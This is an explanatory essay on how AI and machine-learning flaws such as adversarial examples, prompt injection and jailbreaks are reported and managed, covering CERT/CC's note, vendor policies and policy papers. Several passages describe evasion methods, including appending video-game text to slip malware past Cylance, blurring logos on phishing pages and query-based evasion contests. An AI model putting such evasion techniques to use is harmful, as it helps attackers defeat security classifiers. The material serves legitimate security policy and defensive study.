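A product record usually starts with a report to the vendor, and few AI vendors explicitly invite reports of adversarial examples. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies.

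Counting how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded various flaws, they found:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a chatbot | 1 | 6 |

Adversarial examples have an acceptance rate of 80%, but based on only five mentions. At most four of the 264 vendors, or 1.5%, explicitly accept them. Microsoft's policy, for example, describes them as inputs that reliably produce a "highly unexpected output".

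A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention AI. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has such a policy but has patched a prompt injection flaw. The sample is also weighted toward chatbots, coding assistants and data-analysis software, because Piao and colleagues took it from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. It includes Apple and Microsoft, but provides little evidence about specialist makers of cars, door cameras or face-recognition gates.

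How a researcher describes a flaw may affect whether the vendor accepts it. When policies defined AI flaws by the security goal they violated, such as unauthorized access to data, they accepted those flaws 91% of the time. "A stranger can unlock this phone" is probably a better report than "this classifier has adversarial examples", even if both rest on the same experiment. Apple's Face ID record describes the flaw in the first way.

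Some vendors object that they cannot patch a model as they would patch code. OpenAI excludes model security issues from its bug bounty program because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly, and it takes such reports through another channel. The analysts had a similar worry about giving the note a CVE-ID. Apple's updates show that a vendor can still do something useful about a specific attack.

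Reporting a flaw also does not guarantee that it will be fixed. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Boucher and colleagues told several companies that imperceptible changes to a text's encoding could fool their commercial language models. Boucher's group got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### Choosing a level

The company with a people counter at its door could use several of these levels at different times. Before it buys the counter, it has no product version to look up, but it can use the weakness category to write the contract, for example by requiring the seller to explain how the system handles people who dress to fool it. Once the counter is running, the company needs a product record with version numbers that its vulnerability scanner can match.

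A record for the underlying model would mainly help the counter's manufacturer, which knows whether it started from YOLOv2. The buyer usually doesn't know, so the manufacturer should test the derived model and publish its own record if the shirt works against it.

Even without a CVE-ID, a general note is still useful as a warning that the next version of a product will probably have the same type of flaw, as Face ID's did. CERT/CC's later notes on AI have been narrower, covering particular products or, in one case, jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. The analysts who preferred a category for gradient descent were right, but the category will be of little help to people who run these systems unless vendors also publish records when someone fools a particular product.

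## How did security and machine-learning researchers receive the note?

Few people responded publicly to CERT/CC's note. Microsoft did in October 2020, when it cited the note as a sign that attacks on machine learning were already a problem. Web searches turn up no news story, forum thread or machine-learning paper responding to it, although search engines may have missed some. Researchers and policy analysts have written much more about the later workshop paper by Spring and colleagues, and about how to handle flaws that have no patch.

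The note gave readers little to react to, since it named no products and had no CVE-ID. Machine-learning researchers had even less reason to respond, because they had known about the flaw for years.

Spring and colleagues expected security and machine-learning researchers to be confused if the flaw got a CVE-ID. Nobody has been able to test this prediction because the flaw never got one. Many of these researchers probably never saw the note, so their silence about it doesn't show that they were confused by it or disagreed with it.

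### Microsoft's citation

Microsoft mentioned the note when it launched the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of methods for attacking machine-learning systems. Microsoft built the matrix with MITRE, and 11 organizations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of hackers' techniques, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new format. Microsoft and MITRE first filled the matrix with methods they had checked against systems in real use.

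In the announcement, Microsoft complained that security analysts generally saw the risk to machine learning as "a futuristic concern", although attacks were "now on the uptick". It gave two examples from 2020: CERT/CC's note and the first CVE-ID for a machine-learning component in a commercial product, presumably the Proofpoint case.

Researchers found the Proofpoint flaw, and CERT/CC's note describes published experiments, so neither example is an attack by a criminal. The two examples show that the institutions that track vulnerabilities had begun to take machine learning seriously, which is a weaker claim than Microsoft's. Microsoft also reported "a notable increase in attacks on commercial ML systems" over the previous four years, but gave no figures.

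The survey by Microsoft's researchers is better evidence that the subject needed attention. Of 28 organizations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The group included Fortune 500 companies, governments, nonprofits and small businesses, so the problem was not limited to firms with no security staff. The survey covered the kind of reader CERT/CC may have wanted to reach, but it was finished by February 2020, a month before the note came out, so it can't show whether the note reached them.

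The citation is also weak evidence that word of the note had spread. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who co-wrote Microsoft's announcement, was the lead author of the taxonomy that CERT/CC had used in the note. The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent organization, had advised Microsoft on the matrix.

The same few people appear throughout the policy debate that followed. Spring commented on drafts of the two main policy papers, one from Stanford and one from Georgetown. In 2022 Spring and Kumar organized a workshop with authors from each paper. The papers broadly agree, but they are not independent of each other or of CERT/CC.

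### Stanford's answer to the workshop paper

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021), James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto of Stanford concluded that machine-learning flaws "already fit" the existing practice of finding, reporting and managing vulnerabilities. They were answering a question that Spring and colleagues had left open in the workshop paper, which they quote several times.

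They based this on the three things that security staff traditionally protect: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker who recovers private training data from a model violates confidentiality, and one who makes a classifier give a wrong answer violates integrity. If the owner then stops trusting the system and switches it off, the attack has also made it unavailable.

This is a good argument that attacks on classifiers are security problems, but it doesn't show that the existing procedures can deal with them. Dempsey and Grotto were themselves unsure whether the CVE and CVSS systems could be adapted, and thought that scoring these flaws would be harder than giving them identifiers. They also saw that an embargo is pointless when nobody knows how to write a fix.

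Dempsey and Grotto therefore expected owners to concentrate on limiting the damage, and more often to decide against using a model at all. They asked whether developers and users should assume that every machine-learning model is vulnerable, even if nobody has reported a flaw in it. They were reluctant to rule out machine learning in safety-critical systems, but wanted risk assessments to lean toward assuming that models are vulnerable. This is close to what CERT/CC had told its readers. It is a sensible starting point, though it doesn't help a buyer choose between two vulnerable products.

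Dempsey and Grotto addressed most of their recommendations to the US government. In September 2020 CISA had ordered federal agencies to publish policies for receiving vulnerability reports, and they wanted the government to state explicitly that those policies cover AI. They also wanted AI products to come with a list of the pretrained models inside them, as part of the "software bill of materials" that the government was starting to ask its suppliers for. With such a list, the buyer of a door camera could at least find out that it contained YOLOv2.

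They did not want to wait for CVE-IDs before doing any of this. But they recognized that automated tools depend on those identifiers, and suggested that the government fund research on managing large numbers of AI flaws without CVE-IDs.

### Who has to act when there is no patch?

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) expected that mitigation would largely replace patching and that much of the responsibility for security would move from vendors to users.

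One of their examples is the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers robust. Its developers trained it on more than a billion additional images, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. Another example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, shows that a vendor may sell a product with a known flaw rather than fix it. OpenAI found a bug in how it had prepared the training data, but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

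Lohn and Hoffman compare such products to software that its maker no longer supports. The 2017 WannaCry attack hit Britain's National Health Service hard, partly because the service was still running Windows XP, for which no patch was available. People who keep using such software accept the risk, so they need to know about it. But disclosure rules mostly concern when and how to tell the vendor. The British government does not disclose flaws in products that are "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing one flaw in such a product achieves nothing. Under that policy, CERT/CC would have had no reason to publish its note. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosure to inform users directly, as CERT/CC had tried to do.

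Their third point is that many systems adapt to their users. A phone that learns its owner's face may develop a weakness that no other phone has, in which case the version number isn't enough to tell who is at risk. This can happen, but adversarial examples often work on quite different classifiers, so slightly adjusted copies of one model probably share many of their weaknesses.

Lohn and Hoffman also think that published attacks on machine learning are less dangerous than published attacks on ordinary software. If an army paints a pattern on a missile launcher to hide it from an automatic detector, the pattern has to work from every angle and in every light, because recognizing the launcher in a single video frame is enough to expose it. They conclude that researchers should publish working attacks more freely, since defenders need them for testing and attackers gain little. Their argument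 is reasonable for a missile launcher but less convincing for a spam filter or a face-recognition gate, where an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

Moving responsibility to users has a weakness, because a hospital or pharmacy cannot retrain the model in a product it has bought and may not know that the product contains one. Spring, whom Lohn and Hoffman thank for comments, later argued at CISA that manufacturers should instead take responsibility for their customers' security. Apple's repeated updates to Face ID show that a vendor can do a lot without a complete fix. Users will have to make some new decisions, such as whether to turn off face recognition on a phone with sensitive data, but it would be a mistake to excuse vendors because their fixes are imperfect.

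### The 2022 workshop

In July 2022 CSET and Stanford brought together people from industry, universities, law and government to discuss the same questions. Musser, Lohn and colleagues, including Spring, reported the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023). Like the Stanford paper, the report cites the workshop paper by Spring and colleagues but not the note.

The participants agreed that CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many types of AI flaw, and saw no need for separate procedures. They wanted security teams and machine-learning researchers to experiment with the existing ones. They also warned companies against handing the work to their current security staff without giving them training and more resources.

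Participants disagreed about whether coordinated disclosure should change. One argued for more secrecy, because publishing a flaw that has no patch makes an attack more likely. Another argued for less, because users can protect themselves only if they know about the flaw, and there is no point in waiting for a patch that will never come. CERT/CC's note fits the second view, but it is an easy case, since the research was already public. The first view is stronger when someone discovers a new way to fool a particular product and its owners cannot respond quickly.

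Part of the difficulty was vocabulary. According to Musser and colleagues, security staff distinguish between fixing a flaw and mitigating it, but machine-learning engineers generally don't, so the two groups can easily misunderstand each other. The participants also found it hard to say what counts as an attack. Sunglasses, for example, make a person harder for a face-recognition system to identify, but most people who wear them are not attacking the system.

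Several participants thought that companies had reasons to avoid looking for these flaws, since a company that never tests its classifier has nothing embarrassing to report. News of an "AI vulnerability" attracts more attention than news of an ordinary bug, and there was no established practice for disclosing one. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defenses "can take hundreds".

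The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has acted against companies that failed to protect customers' data. Drawing on the lawyers' contribution, Musser and colleagues can imagine it doing the same to a company that deploys a vulnerable AI system, especially if the flaw is common to all machine-learning models and the company could reasonably have anticipated it. The FTC had brought no such case when they wrote, and they considered its authority uncertain. They don't connect this argument to CERT/CC's note, but a public warning from CERT/CC would make it harder for the company to argue that it could not have known.

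They saw no need for new laws against attacking AI. The main US anti-hacking law depends largely on whether someone got into a computer without permission, and putting tape on a stop sign to fool a car doesn't involve that. But if somebody got hurt, prosecutors could probably charge whoever put up the tape with endangerment.

### A separate system for "flaws"

Some later researchers preferred to create new disclosure processes. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell and colleagues proposed a process modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure but designed for machine learning, with an independent panel to settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues addressed general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who test these systems, and a better way to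 share reports with everyone a flaw may affect.

Both groups use the word "flaw" to include problems that are not security vulnerabilities. For example, a device that counts customers entering a pharmacy has such a flaw if it misses people in winter hats, and the pharmacy would want the manufacturer to know. The case for a reporting channel would be stronger if the device missed people with dark skin.

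Dempsey and Grotto's earlier warning against separating AI from the rest of computer security applies here. The same hat is a security problem at a locked door. With two reporting systems, whoever discovers it would have to know how each customer uses the counter before deciding where to report it. A single channel for both kinds of report would avoid this.

Neither proposal would do much about the flaw described in CERT/CC's note. A panel could rule that training by gradient descent is flawed, but there would still be nobody to send the report to. The proposals are more useful for a flaw that several identifiable companies share, and coordinators such as CERT/CC already pass on reports of that kind.

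### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A more basic objection is that criminals don't attack classifiers the way researchers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) base this argument on the practices of several companies, including Meta, where one of them worked.

Security researchers reason that attackers use the cheapest method that works, and that defenders spend money on stopping the attacks that do the most harm. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a public discussion that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example. Since criminals already had plenty of other ways past malware detectors, Berlin saw no reason to give this one priority. That reasoning is sound as long as those other ways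 are cheaper.

Their main evidence is the study of phishing pages that NIST cites. For that study, two of them looked through a commercial detector's uncertain cases by eye and picked out 100 evasive pages. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), and some pages used more than one. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

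Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain how the attackers made these pages, because nobody can tell from a picture whether an attacker computed a gradient. The sample also contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a page that an attacker had optimized until the detector confidently passed it. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common, but it does not establish that sophisticated ones are rare.

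Facebook runs several checks for spam before a classifier examines a post's content. It first checks whether a program rather than a person is posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen and whether it behaves like a normal user's. A spammer who tries thousands of versions of a picture, as many query-access attacks require, is likely to fail the first check. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. This description comes from an insider, not an independent test, but it explains defense in depth much more concretely than CERT/CC's note does.

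The third piece of evidence partly supports CERT/CC. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them, without changing how the pages looked. They could not inspect the detectors, only submit pages and see the scores. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
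|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, who finished on the last of 42 days |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

CERT/CC wrote that an adversary who can interact with a classifier can always fool it, and these results fit that claim. But CERT/CC estimated the effort as seconds to weeks of computing time, which leaves out skilled labor, the main effort for attackers like the winners. They needed few queries because they knew a great deal about web pages and worked carefully, although they also spent some of the 42 days waiting to see what their rivals would do.

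Academic research has focused mainly on images. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five experimented on a real machine-learning system. Surveys of practitioners over roughly the same period found little change in attitude. When researchers asked hundreds of practitioners in 2022 about defending against such attacks, the general response was "Why do so?" These surveys found no sign that CERT/CC's note had made the people who run these systems more concerned.

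### What this means for the note

The objection applies more to the note's formal definition than to its general warning. The definition requires a change smaller than ε, but criminals who crop a logo or put on a wig are not trying to keep the change small. In the overview, CERT/CC said only that an attacker who can influence the input can force a wrong answer, which is also true of attackers who blur logos. Spring has accepted much of the criticism. In a workshop report, he and his co-authors warn that many studies assume attacks that may be unrealistic, such as changing individual pixels in a picture.

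An attack can be simple to carry out and still depend on close study of the model. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that they could get malicious programs past Cylance, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning, by adding text from a popular video game to the end of the file. The model had learned to treat that text as a sign of harmless software. Spammers had padded their messages in the same way 15 years earlier. Once the researchers had published the method, an attacker needed no knowledge of machine learning to use it.

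Cylance responded by removing the features that were easiest to manipulate and training the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. In its earlier note on the case, CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the specific text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. It also warned that Skylight's method would probably work on other security products that use machine learning.

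Confirmed attacks by criminals are harder to find. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A month later, Musser and colleagues looked at MITRE's collection of case studies and found only one real attack of a type that researchers commonly study. That attack corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within hours of its launch. It was a case of poisoning, which the note does not cover.

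More recent product records, such as the one for Windows Hello, describe flaws, not observed attacks. The best evidence of criminals attacking deployed classifiers is still the phishing pages and the crude disguises that people have used against ID.me.

These counts are probably too low. Few security teams have the expertise to recognize an attack on a model, and Musser and colleagues found no trusted forum where companies could tell each other about attacks. A company that notices an attack has little to gain by announcing it. Crude attacks are also the easiest to spot. An analyst can see that a logo is blurred, but a carefully computed change may look like an ordinary mistake by the classifier.
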